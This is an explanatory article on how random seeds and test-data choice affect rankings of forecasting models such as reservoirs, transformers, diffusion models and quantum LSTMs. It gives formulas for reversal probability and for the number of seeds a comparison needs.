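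On the quarterly series, the ESN came second with 1.111, behind ES-RNN at 1.097 and ahead of the exponential-smoothing model ETS at 1.121. Both gaps are at least three times the quarterly seed spread, so a new seed would be unlikely to change the ESN's rank. The choice of series makes that rank more doubtful, because Häußer found no significant difference between the ESN and either model in pairwise tests across the 1,200 series.

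### Chaotic systems

Older studies of chaotic systems report much larger differences between draws. *Good and bad predictions* (Haluszczynski and Räth, 2019) ran 1,000 seeds for each of a range of spectral radii, using 300-unit reservoirs that learned the three-coordinate Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard chaotic systems. All seeds for a system used the same training data and were compared with the same true path, so differences between runs with the same spectral radius came only from the random input and reservoir weights.

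A forecast of a chaotic system can succeed by following the true path for a while and, after departing from it, by still moving the way the system does. Haluszczynski and Räth measured the first kind of success by the *forecast horizon*, the number of steps before the error in any coordinate exceeds a fixed threshold. One of their measures of the second was the correlation dimension, which describes how a path fills space. It is 0 for a single point, 1 for a simple closed loop and about 2 for the Lorenz system.

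Two of their Lorenz runs, both with a spectral radius of 0.3, show how different the outcomes can be:

| | First seed | Second seed | True system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before leaving the true path | about 200 | under 100 | |
| Correlation dimension | 1.992 | 0.007 | 2.026 |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | 0.851 | 0.420 | 0.878 |

The first run stayed accurate for about 3.6 Lyapunov times and the second for less than 1.8. A Lyapunov time is the inverse of the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the rate at which small errors grow. The first run then continued to trace the Lorenz system's familiar butterfly shape, while the second soon stopped moving.

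Haluszczynski and Räth chose these two runs as examples of a good and a bad result, so the runs don't represent the typical difference between seeds. But such variation was common across the full set of runs. Even at the best spectral radius for the Lorenz system, 0.1, the draws' correlation dimensions and Lyapunov exponents filled a region extending five standard deviations from the true averages. The standard deviations come from 1,000 simulations of the true equations, so they measure how much these quantities vary when the model is perfect and only the starting point changes.

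For the Rössler system, the best spectral radius was 0.4. At that setting, some runs followed the true path for 500 to almost 1,000 steps (about 2.7 to 5.4 Lyapunov times), but many runs reproduced the system's long-term behaviour poorly. Haluszczynski and Räth present the forecast horizons as scatter plots, without a mean or standard deviation. The plots show that the horizons cluster, because a forecast typically leaves the true path after completing a loop. A slightly worse draw can therefore shorten the horizon by a whole loop.

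Running many seeds also changed a conclusion about the spectral radius. Pathak and colleagues had reported that a reservoir with a spectral radius of 1.2 reproduced the long-term behaviour of the Lorenz system and one with a radius of 1.45 did not. In the 2019 study, which used a slightly modified Lorenz system, none of the 1,000 draws at either value fell within the five-standard-deviation region, and smaller radii worked better.

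### Typical draws and failed draws

Better settings reduce the variation but don't necessarily remove the failures. Haluszczynski, Aumeier and colleagues (*Reducing network size and improving prediction stability of reservoir computing*, 2020) tuned a 200-unit reservoir for the same modified Lorenz system. They chose the spectral radius, the size of the input weights and the ridge penalty by the average forecast horizon over 30 realisations, which avoids fitting the settings to one realisation. They then ran 500 realisations with those settings.

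The median correlation dimension was 1.96, almost the same as the 1.97 measured for the true system, so a typical realisation was very accurate. The mean was only 1.85, and the 5th percentile was about 1, which means that about one in 20 realisations produced something no more complex than a closed loop. Each realisation also had its own starting point, so the figures include some variation that doesn't come from the reservoir.

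A standard deviation describes results like these poorly because it would suggest moderate variation around 1.85, when most realisations were close to 1.96 and a few were far below. A single run would probably make the model look better than its average, but a failed run would make it look useless.

Haluszczynski and colleagues also made failures rarer by removing the 10 percent of units with the largest readout coefficients and training the readout again. The median stayed at 1.96, but the mean rose to 1.89 and the 5th percentile to 1.6. New reservoirs built with 180 units and the same spectral radius as the reduced ones did slightly worse than the original 200-unit reservoirs, so neither the smaller size nor the changed radius explains the improvement. The result is consistent with large coefficients making a readout fragile, but Haluszczynski and colleagues did not establish why the removal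 helps.

The scale of the inputs had an even larger effect. Multiplying everything that enters the tanh function by 5.9 roughly reproduces a common default, in which input weights lie between −1 and 1. With that scaling, many values reached the flat parts of the tanh curve, and all 300 realisations missed the system's long-term behaviour. Without it, most results clustered closely around the true values. A seed spread therefore applies to one combination of model, settings and data, and a spread measured with well-tuned settings is a poor guide to the same type of reservoir with default ones.

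### When the draw matters more than the design

*Optimal Connectivity of Random Boolean Networks for Reservoir Computing* (Vibe, Hubin and Nichele, 2026) is a large study that compares the effect of the random draw with the effect of design choices. It separates the two effects unusually well, but its tasks are not forecasting, so its percentages do not carry over to forecast errors. Each reservoir has 512 units that are either on or off. Random wiring determines which units affect each other, and each unit follows a random rule for switching on or off.

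Vibe and colleagues tested 7,560 reservoir designs and built each one 20 times with different random wiring and rules, for a total of 151,200 reservoirs. They scored every reservoir on 16 variants of two tasks. In both, the reservoir received a stream of bits, and its readout was used to compute, after a delay, whether most of three or five of those bits were ones (the majority task) or whether the number of ones among them was odd (the parity task).

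Each reservoir processed all 32,768 possible patterns of 15 bits, divided between training and testing. Changing the test patterns moved accuracy by about 0.64 percentage points, so larger differences between reservoirs of the same design must come mainly from the random draw of the reservoir. For the best design on each task variant, the standard deviation across reservoirs ranged from 1.4 to 19.5 points and exceeded 4 points in 14 of the 16 variants.

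The best of 20 reservoirs with the same design was 6 to 28 points more accurate than the median one. Some reservoirs reached 100 percent on the parity task even though the median for their design was about 51 percent, barely better than guessing. These differences were often larger than the effects the study was designed to measure. For example, updating the network twice for each input bit, instead of once, typically reduced accuracy by 3 to 11 points.

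Across all designs, the draw explained between 16 and 65 percent of the variance in accuracy, depending on the task variant. It explained more than half on three variants, all parity tasks in which the readout used only the network's final state. The share is high on these tasks partly because few designs did much better than chance, so the designs hardly differed and a few lucky reservoirs accounted for much of the remaining variation. The share therefore depends on which designs a study includes as well as on how much each design's accuracy varies between draws.

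Vibe and colleagues guarded against the problem that affected seed 42 by choosing the best designs on 12 reservoirs per design and reporting results on 20 new ones. The chosen designs lost an average of 3.4 to 10.5 points on the new reservoirs when at most 64 units received the input, and the largest drop was 22.6 points. The average drop was only 0.4 to 1.7 points when 256 or 512 units received the input. Even when a design is chosen using 12 reservoirs, much of its apparent advantage can therefore be due to luck.

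### A reversal among trained forecasters

The seed can still matter after training. *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026) compared six models on six public datasets. Each model used the last 96 values to forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720, giving 24 combinations of dataset and horizon.

PatchTST and iTransformer are transformers, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input to combine. CSDI and SIMS-TS are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a forecast. Abraha and Lucet developed SIMS-TS themselves. They trained each of these four models once with each of three seeds. The other two models, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, are pretrained and gave the same forecasts every time.

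| Model | Mean MSE, seed 42 | Mean MSE, three seeds | Published seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.353 | 0.357 | 0.003 |
| iTransformer | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.001 |
| SIMS-TS | 0.471 | 0.474 | 0.016 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0 |
| CSDI | 0.519 | 0.604 | 0.061 |

On seed 42, CSDI narrowly beat both Chronos models and took fourth place. On seeds 43 and 44 it came last. Its average error over the three seeds is 0.604, so the other two runs must have averaged about 0.647. A study that used only seed 42 would have reported CSDI as level with Chronos-Bolt, although CSDI's three-seed average error was 16 percent higher.

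The published spread of 0.061 probably understates the variation. These scores give a standard deviation of 0.061 only if the sum of squared deviations is divided by three, the number of seeds. The usual sample estimate divides by one less than the number of seeds, in this case two, which gives about 0.075. This choice changes the result by more than a fifth with three seeds, though it would hardly matter with 30.

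Almost all the increase in CSDI's error came from two datasets. Its average MSE rose from 0.661 on seed 42 to 0.853 over three seeds on ETTh2, one of the electricity-transformer datasets, and from 0.658 to 0.980 on Exchange, a dataset of currency rates. On the other four datasets, the average changed by at most 0.012.

In both datasets, the level shifts between the input period and the forecast period. Different draws may continue such shifts differently, much as the two tanh curves at the start diverged beyond their training point. SIMS-TS removes the average level and scale of each input window and restores them in the forecast, which could explain why it varied less. But the level also shifts in ETTm2, where CSDI was stable, so these shifts can't be the whole explanation.

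Averaging over 24 combinations did little to reduce the spread between seeds because a few combinations had much larger errors than the rest. With seed 42, CSDI had an MSE of 0.152 for the shortest Exchange forecasts and 1.451 for the longest, so a given percentage change in the error on the longest forecasts affects the overall average almost ten times as much as the same percentage change on the shortest. The failed series under seed 840 had a similar effect on Häußer's average, even though it was only one of 2,400 series.

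### Where rankings held

The top three models in Abraha and Lucet's comparison kept their order on all three seeds. Dividing the gap between neighbouring models by the larger of their two published seed spreads helps explain why:

| Models compared | Gap over three seeds | Gap divided by spread | Same order on every seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer and SIMS-TS | 0.112 | 7.0 | yes |
| SIMS-TS and Chronos-Bolt | 0.046 | 2.9 | yes |
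| PatchTST and iTransformer | 0.005 | 1.7 | yes |
| Chronos-Bolt and CSDI | 0.084 | 1.4 | no |

CSDI's average is much further from its neighbour's than PatchTST's is, yet only CSDI changed places. Whether a ranking holds depends less on the size of the gap than on the ratio of the gap to the spread. PatchTST and iTransformer finished in the same order all three times, but two equally good models would do so with probability one quarter, so their order is less certain than it may appear.

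The overall ranking can also hide changes on individual datasets. On Exchange, PatchTST was slightly ahead of Chronos-2 on seed 42 (0.371 against 0.374) but behind it over three seeds (0.384 against 0.374).

Abraha and Lucet ran three other diffusion models with only one seed. These models' errors were 3.2 to 4.5 times that of SIMS-TS, a difference that even a spread as large as CSDI's would not account for. The differences in the neural-activity benchmark SpikeProphecy and in Häußer's comparison of good and bad leak rates were also many times larger than any likely effect of the seed.

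The stable results also come from averages over many forecasts in which no single failure dominated. Häußer's quarterly scores are the best example. The largest MASE on any quarterly series was between 7.23 and 7.30 under every seed, so no seed produced a failure like seed 840's, and the average scores differed by at most 0.011. A small spread across three runs is weaker evidence of stability. If one seed in 20 produces a failure, there is an 86 percent chance that none of the three runs will fail.

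A ranking based on several seeds can still change with the data. Abraha and Lucet's main model for forecasting gas well production, Physics-SIMS-TS, averages forecasts from five separately trained networks. On 2,472 test wells in Pennsylvania, it had an MSE of 0.00916, against 0.00910 for a PatchTST ensemble of the same size. With a new split into training and test wells, it had the lower MSE, 0.00868 against 0.00886.

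The five networks averaged for the second Physics-SIMS-TS result had errors from 0.00893 to 0.00930, a range twice the difference between the two ensembles' errors. Averaging five forecasts reduces that variation but doesn't eliminate it. The new division also required new training runs, so the reversal could have come from the change in wells, the change in seeds or both.

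## How often one draw gives the wrong order, and how many seeds are enough

In Abraha and Lucet's comparison, models generally kept their order when the gap between them was large relative to their seed spreads. If scores are roughly normal across seeds, the ratio of gap to spread determines how likely a ranking reversal is and how many seeds a comparison needs.

### The reversal formula

Suppose model A has a lower average error over seeds than model B. Let Δ be the gap between the two averages, and let σA and σB be the seed spreads. If a forecaster runs each model once with independent seeds, B's score minus A's score has a mean of Δ. The variances of independent scores add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(σA² + σB²), the *combined spread*. The ranking reverses when the difference falls below zero. If both scores are normal, the probability of that is

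P(reversal) = Φ(−Δ / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A deterministic benchmark has no seed spread, so the formula for a comparison with one is Φ(−Δ/σ), where σ is the seed spread of the other model. If the forecaster compares averages over n seeds per model, both variances shrink by a factor of n and the formula becomes

Φ(−√n · Δ / √(σA² + σB²))

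When two models have equal seed spreads and the gap between them is one seed spread, single runs put them in the wrong order 24 percent of the time. This falls to 8 percent with four seeds each and 1.3 percent with ten. If one of the two is a deterministic benchmark, a single run of the other gives the wrong order 16 percent of the time.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) suggest calling one model better than another only if it has at least a 75 percent chance of winning a single comparison and the result is also statistically significant. If both models' scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a 75 percent chance corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations between their means.

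They also used their results for five deep-learning tasks to simulate the common practice of running each model once and accepting any improvement above a threshold. They set the threshold at about two standard deviations of a score to match typical published improvements. This practice accepted false improvements about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of the meaningful ones. The reversal formula gives a similar false-positive rate. For two equally good models, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so it exceeds 2σ in a given direction 8 percent of the time.

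### One revenue series and ten seeds

In their November 2026 study, Maheshwari and colleagues report enough detail to check the formula on forecasting models. They tested whether quantum circuits improve forecasts of monthly revenue. The 96 observed months were too few for longer-range comparisons, so they extended the series to 1,056 months using a statistical generator fitted to only the first 60 observed months. The generator combines a Gaussian process, which supplies the trend and seasonal pattern, with a hidden Markov model that switches the series between two levels.

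Every model received the previous four months and forecast the next one. Months 1 to 739 gave 735 training pairs. The next 158 months were used for validation, mainly to decide when to stop training, and the last 159 were used for testing.

The quantum LSTM replaces the linear map in each of an LSTM's four gates with a two-qubit circuit. Only 48 of its 2,105 trainable parameters are in the circuits. A comparison with a full-size LSTM alone could not separate the effect of the circuits from that of the small size and unusual architecture. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore added an ordinary LSTM of about the same size as the quantum one, and a matched classical control that replaces each circuit with a small classical block with the same number of inputs and outputs. They also gave the classical and quantum reservoirs 12 features each and tried two readouts on both, ridge regression and a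 small neural network.

| Model | Trainable parameters | Mean RMSE | Seed spread | Seeds better than SARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size LSTM | 265,473 | 0.0998 | 0.0001 | 10 of 10 |
| Quantum LSTM | 2,105 | 0.1001 | 0.0007 | 9 of 10 |
| Matched classical control | 2,097 | 0.1000 | 0.0003 | 10 of 10 |
| Small LSTM | 2,038 | 0.1000 | 0.0001 | 10 of 10 |
| Classical reservoir, ridge readout | 13 | 0.1001 | 0.0005 | 10 of 10 |
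| Classical reservoir, neural readout | 225 | 0.0998 | 0.0009 | 10 of 10 |
| Quantum reservoir, ridge readout | 13 | 0.1176 | 0.0116 | 0 of 10 |
| Quantum reservoir, neural readout | 225 | 0.1170 | 0.0110 | 0 of 10 |

The quantum LSTM matched an LSTM 126 times its size, but so did both small classical networks. Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that they could not attribute the quantum model's efficiency to its quantum circuits. The most accurate models improved on SARIMA, the best deterministic benchmark (RMSE 0.1018), by only about 2 percent.

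### Checking the formula

Maheshwari and colleagues counted how often one model beat another when both had the same seed number. For four pairs, the formula and the counts compare as follows:

| Better on average | Worse on average | Gap | Combined spread | Predicted reversals | Observed reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size LSTM | Quantum LSTM | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 34% | 3 of 10 |
| Classical reservoir, neural readout | Classical reservoir, ridge readout | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 39% | 4 of 10 |
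| Classical reservoir, ridge readout | Quantum reservoir, ridge readout | 0.0175 | 0.0116 | 7% | 0 of 10 |
| Quantum LSTM | SARIMA | 0.0018 | 0.0007 | 0.5% | 1 of 10 |

The first three predictions agree well with the counts, but ten comparisons are a weak test. Three reversals in ten are compatible with any true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, ten comparisons would contain no reversals about half the time.

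The two readouts of the classical reservoir also violate the assumption of independence, because each seed gives them the same reservoir, and a draw with poor features probably hurts both. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the predicted reversal rate would be 30 percent instead of 39, which would fit four reversals in ten about as well.

The normal curve probably overestimates how often the quantum reservoir scores very well. It implies that about 6 percent of draws would score below 0.0998, the lowest average of any model in the study. Because part of the series is unpredictable, no draw can score much below that, though a bad draw can score far above it. So the true reversal rate may be below 7 percent.

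The comparison with SARIMA shows the opposite problem. One quantum LSTM seed had a higher error than SARIMA, so its error was at least 0.0017 above the quantum LSTM's average. That seed accounts for more than half of the variance over the ten seeds and raises the average by about 0.0002, which is most of the gap between the quantum LSTM and the full-size LSTM.

The sign of that gap is therefore uncertain. If the true gap and spreads equalled the estimates, averages over ten seeds would still come out in the wrong order 9 percent of the time. *Learning Temporal Patterns in Financial Time Series* (Maheshwari, Hellstern and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found the quantum LSTM slightly better than the LSTM on a single series and called the improvement "small but consistent". It didn't report how many seeds were used. The data and training split were different, so the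 later result doesn't refute the earlier one, but a change of seed could easily reverse a difference that small.

The reversal probability also depends on how far ahead the models forecast. Maheshwari and colleagues produced 24-month forecasts from 136 starting points in the test window by feeding each forecast back as an input. Over 24 months, the full-size LSTM averaged 0.1273 and the quantum LSTM 0.1315, and the LSTM won with all ten seeds. One month ahead, the quantum reservoir with a ridge readout lost to SARIMA with every seed, but over 24 months it averaged 0.1500 against SARIMA's 0.1576. Its spread across seeds tripled to 0.0347, so the formula gives a 41 percent chance that a single draw loses to SARIMA, and three of the ten draws did.

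### Less training data

Maheshwari and colleagues then repeated the one-month-ahead experiment, training on only the first 96 months, which gives 92 pairs. They kept the same validation and test windows.

| Model | Mean RMSE, 92 pairs | Seed spread, 92 pairs | Seed spread, 735 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size LSTM | 0.1005 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Quantum LSTM | 0.1157 | 0.0148 | 0.0007 |
| Matched classical control | 0.1149 | 0.0147 | 0.0003 |
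| Small LSTM | 0.1006 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Classical reservoir, ridge readout | 0.1025 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Quantum reservoir, ridge readout | 0.1237 | 0.0099 | 0.0116 |

The quantum LSTM's spread was about 21 times larger with the short history. Maheshwari and colleagues point to the narrow interface shared by the quantum LSTM and its classical control, which compresses all the information reaching the gates into four numbers. With 92 training pairs, both models failed on some seeds. The quantum circuits can't be the main reason for the larger spread, because the classical control had almost the same mean and spread. The small number of parameters can't be the main reason either, because the small LSTM was as stable as before.

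The quantum reservoir had a slightly smaller spread with less data. Training never changes its circuit, so a longer history cannot make up for a poor draw. A spread measured on a long series may not apply to a short one, and more data may not reduce it.

### When some seeds fail

For the models trained on 92 pairs, the formula predicts that a single run of the quantum LSTM would beat the full-size LSTM 15 percent of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are normally distributed across runs, which would put one quantum LSTM run in 20 below 0.0914. That is much lower than any model's average error, even with eight times as much training data.

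Two groups of seeds would explain the numbers better. Five seeds at about 0.101 and five at about 0.130 would give approximately the reported mean and spread. A network that had learned nothing and always forecast the average of the test values would have an RMSE equal to their standard deviation, 0.132. The scores could divide differently, but this pattern fits the report that some seeds failed. If the five working seeds were as good as the full-size LSTM, they would win half of their comparisons, and the reversal rate would be 25 percent.

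Rare failures can make the normal formula much less accurate. Suppose a model scores 1.00 on 95 percent of seeds and 3.00 on the rest, where lower is better, for an average of 1.10, and a deterministic benchmark scores 1.05. The formula gives a 45 percent chance that a single run favours the model, which has the worse average, but the true chance is 95 percent. The formula can't give a chance above 50 percent for the wrong order, because it assumes that the median score equals the mean.

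Averages over many seeds are closer to normally distributed, but only once the sample is large enough to include failures. If 5 percent of seeds fail, a forecaster needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. When failures occur, the failure rate and the typical score of the working seeds describe a model better than a mean and standard deviation.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

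A standard test at the 5 percent level finds a difference between two averages if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error here is the combined spread divided by √n. *Power* is the probability that the test finds a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, where 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80 percent of the time. Solving for n gives the number of seeds per model:

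n = 7.85 · (σA² + σB²) / Δ²

For the full-size and quantum LSTMs, this is 7.85 × 0.00000050 / 0.00000009, or about 44 seeds per model. For the classical and quantum reservoirs with ridge readouts, it is about 4 seeds per model. The formula assumes the spreads are known, which matters when n is so small. Correcting for that with the t distribution raises the reservoir figure to about 6.

| Gap divided by combined spread | Reversals, one seed each | Reversals, averages of ten seeds | Seeds per model for 80% power |
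|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 21% | 126 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% | 32 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 7% | under 0.1% | 4 |

Choosing a model takes fewer runs than demonstrating that one is better. About 15 seeds per model would put the two LSTMs in the right order 95 percent of the time, if the estimated gap and spreads were correct.

The number of seeds needed rises with the square of the precision required. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to AI agents and reports that it takes about 9 runs per agent to detect a difference of two percentage points and 36 to detect a difference of one.

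The models also don't need equal numbers of runs. Almost all the variation in the LSTM comparison comes from the quantum LSTM, so 49 seeds for it and 7 for the full-size LSTM would give the same power as 44 each, with 56 runs in total instead of 88. A deterministic benchmark needs only one run.

Training time is rarely a good reason to use a single draw of a reservoir. In the November study, a reservoir with a ridge readout took between 0.01 and 0.11 seconds to train. A quantum LSTM took 208 seconds on one processor core and a full-size LSTM took 35, so 44 seeds of each would take about three hours.

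Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives a version of the formula for paired runs, n ≈ 8/(Δ/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the difference between two models run with the same seed. If the models' scores are independent, s equals the combined spread and the two formulas agree. Two readouts that share a reservoir may have a smaller s and need fewer seeds. Using the same seed number for two different networks doesn't by itself reduce s, because they can use the random numbers in a different order. For a gap of 0.2s, the formula gives about 200 seeds, so the figure of nearly 80 elsewhere in the tutorial is too low.

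### Few seeds give a poor estimate of the spread

These calculations require the seed spreads, which a forecaster usually has to estimate from a few trial runs. If the scores are normally distributed with true spread σ, and s² is the sample variance from m seeds, then (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval for σ as a multiple of s. The required number of seeds depends on the square of the spread, so its interval is wider in relative terms.

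| Trial seeds | True spread, as a multiple of the estimate | Seeds needed, as a multiple of the calculated number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 40 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

Even when the standard deviation is estimated from ten seeds, the 44 seeds calculated for the LSTM pair could be anything from about 21 to 145. Three seeds give hardly any information about the standard deviation. The diffusion model CSDI, which changed places with Chronos-Bolt in Abraha and Lucet's study, had a sample standard deviation of about 0.075 over three seeds and a gap of 0.084. The formula gives a reversal probability of 13 percent, but given the uncertainty in the standard deviation, it could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 percent, even if the gap is exactly right.

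An average over three seeds can also have the wrong sign. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compares differences from three seeds with averages over 100. In one case, the three differences were 0.0094, −0.011 and 0.025, which average 0.008, while the average over 100 seeds was −0.0035. In another case, the three-seed average was about −0.05 and the 100-seed average was close to zero.

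Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed that underestimating the spread between seeds can lead to planning too few runs. Their tutorial is about reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, but this calculation used two hypothetical algorithms with normally distributed scores and equal seed spreads. Detecting a gap of 0.9 times the spread required 17 seeds per algorithm. If an estimate from five trial seeds had been 40 percent too low, which they describe as a large but possible error, the calculation would have given 7. They recommend using at least 20 trial seeds and more runs than the formula prescribes.

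Medical statisticians face the same problem in clinical trials and have a more precise correction. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that replaces the estimated variance with the upper end of a one-sided confidence interval, often at the 80 percent level. With 10 trial seeds, this multiplies the required number of seeds by 1.67, so the LSTM comparison would need 73 instead of 44. The factor is 4.5 with 3 trial seeds and 1.39 with 20, so a few more trial runs can greatly reduce the number needed later.

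A simulation can replace the normal formula when the scores are skewed. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares training methods by their worst-case scores, which varied a lot between seeds. Its simulation repeatedly drew scores from the five seeds already run, made the baseline's scores 1.5 times as large and applied the planned test. The test detected the difference 33 percent of the time with 5 seeds, 69 percent with 10 and 84 percent with 15. The original five-seed test had found no significant difference, but a new test with 15 seeds found one. Such a simulation only reuses observed scores, so it can't include failed seeds if none of the original five failed.

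### Ranking several models

With more rivals, one of them is more likely to beat the best model through a lucky run. Suppose all models have the same seed spread and the best one leads every rival by one spread. A single run of each model then puts the best one first 76 percent of the time with one rival, but only 45 percent of the time with five.

Statisticians have studied this problem, called *ranking and selection*, since the 1950s. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain why no fixed number of runs can guarantee a correct choice if the gaps between models can be arbitrarily small. The usual solution is to choose an *indifference zone* δ, the smallest gap worth detecting. The guarantee then applies only when the best model leads by more than δ.

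A simple way to calculate n is to divide the permitted error among the rivals. For a 95 percent chance of choosing the best of six models, each of the five comparisons may go wrong with a probability of at most 1 percent. The best model's average must then be 2.33 standard errors ahead, so

n = 2.33² · 2σ² / δ²

For δ = σ, this is 11 seeds per model, compared with 6 for two models and 16 for twenty. The required number grows slowly with the number of models, even though the calculation is cautious because it adds up the error probabilities as if no two rivals could beat the best model in the same comparison. *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion* (2021) notes that such bounds are often poor approximations when there are many candidates.

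Establishing the whole order is harder than finding the best model. Six models form 15 pairs, and testing each pair at 5 percent would often find a difference where none exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by 15, which raises the constant in the power formula from 7.85 to about 14.3. The number of seeds needed depends on the closest pair. In the November study, the quantum LSTM and its classical control differed by 0.00005, and separating them would take about 1,800 seeds per model even without the correction. Maheshwari and colleagues regard differences of around 0.0001 as practically meaningless, so reporting a tie is more useful than giving an exact order.

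Extra seeds are most useful for comparing models with similar performance, so Abraha and Lucet ran clearly worse models, including two of the most computationally demanding, with only one seed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) suggests estimating the probability that each method beats all the others. When several good methods have similar probabilities, there is little basis for naming a winner.

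### Choosing the number in practice

These results lead to a procedure that a forecaster can follow before the main comparison:

1. Run each model with 10 to 20 trial seeds, using the same length of training history and the same forecast horizon as in the main comparison. Choose the settings beforehand with other seeds.
2. Plot the scores and calculate each seed spread. If the scores form separate groups, estimate the failure rate and use a simulation instead of the normal formula.
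3. Set the smallest gap that would affect a decision. The gap in the trial runs is a poor choice, because it may itself be a product of luck.
4. Calculate n with an upper estimate of the variance, and allow for the number of models.
5. Run that many new seeds and compare the averages.

For the two LSTMs, a forecaster might decide that a difference below 0.0005, or half a percent of the error, doesn't matter. With the 1.67 correction for ten trial seeds, the formula gives 27 seeds per model. If only a difference of 0.001, or 1 percent, mattered, 7 would be enough, or about 9 with the t correction. The study's ten seeds were too few to establish a gap of 0.0003 but enough to detect one of 0.001, at least on those 159 test months. More seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from the test window.

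Krishnamachari recommends writing down the rules for excluding failed runs before seeing any results, and never excluding a run because its score is bad. It may be reasonable to rerun a program that crashed because the computer ran out of memory, but a network that trains normally and produces useless forecasts belongs in both the average and the failure rate.

Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant raises the false positive rate. If two models are equally good, testing at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches finds a false difference about 14 percent of the time. Sequential methods use stricter thresholds to control that rate. *AdaStop* (2023) describes one for reinforcement learning that adds scores in stages and stops when it has decided every comparison. In one experiment, a version that could also stop early when it found no difference needed 10 scores per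 algorithm, while the version without this option had used 30 for two of the algorithms.

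## Testing a difference when seeds and test data both vary

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to one fixed test window. A claim about future months has to account for chance variation in both the test period and the seeds.

### The variance formula

Run two models with S seeds each and score them on the same T test periods. Let d(s,t) be model B's loss minus model A's loss for seed s in period t, where the loss might be the squared error. Positive values favour A. Each difference has four parts:

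d(s,t) = Δ + aₛ + bₜ + cₛₜ

Δ is the long-run difference that the forecaster wants to know. Seed s gives A an advantage of aₛ in every period, and period t gives A an advantage of bₜ under every seed. The interaction cₛₜ covers the rest, such as a draw that happens to do well in one particular month. If these parts are independent with mean zero, the average of all S·T differences has variance

σ²seed/S + σ²time/T + σ²interaction/(S·T)

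A two-way analysis of variance can test a difference between models when seeds and test data both vary. In *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, Williams (2026) explains that seeds and test cases are "random factors" because the values used are a sample from many possible ones. The choice of model is a fixed factor. Researchers in Toronto used the same approach in the 1990s, with several training sets in place of seeds.

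Adding seeds reduces the first and third terms but leaves σ²time/T unchanged. That term is also larger when the differences are serially correlated, meaning that a month that favours A tends to follow another that does. If ρₖ is the correlation between bₜ and bₜ₊ₖ, the correction is to multiply σ²time by

1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/T) ρₖ

with the sum running from k = 1 to T − 1. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring months and halves with each further month, the factor is 2.8 for an 18-month window. Those 18 months then contain about as much information as 6.5 independent ones. The interaction term needs a similar correction if a draw's good and bad months come in runs.

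Suppose σ²seed = 0.01, σ²time = 0.09 and σ²interaction = 0.16. The standard error of the average difference is then:

| Seeds | 18 independent months | 18 correlated months | 159 independent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.181 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.126 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
| Unlimited | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.024 |

With 18 independent months, a difference must reach 0.14 to be significant at the 5 percent level, even with unlimited seeds. With ten seeds and 159 months, the threshold falls to 0.08.

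The choice of test data can easily affect a model's score more than the seed does. On hourly air-quality data from Beijing, the best model in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, a recurrent network called a GRU, had an MSE of 0.281. Resampling the test windows gave a 95 percent interval from 0.263 to 0.301, while the scores from three seeds ranged only from 0.281 to 0.285. The GRU's lead may still be real even though the runner-up's interval, 0.282 to 0.322, overlaps its own. Hours that are hard to forecast probably raise both models' errors, and this shared part cancels in the difference d(s,t).

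### What the common tests cover

Forecasters often use the Diebold-Mariano test, which dates from 1995. It takes the loss differences dₜ from one run of each model and computes

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/T)

Here d̄ is the average difference, and ω̂² is the estimated variance of dₜ plus twice its autocovariances (its covariances with its own earlier values). Forecasts h steps ahead usually call for the first h − 1 autocovariances, because neighbouring forecasts cover overlapping periods. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

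The test produces too many false positives when the test window is short. A standard correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies the statistic by √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/T)/T] and compares the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For 18 test months (T = 18), the multiplier is 0.97 for forecasts one month ahead (h = 1) but 0.36 for those twelve months ahead (h = 12).

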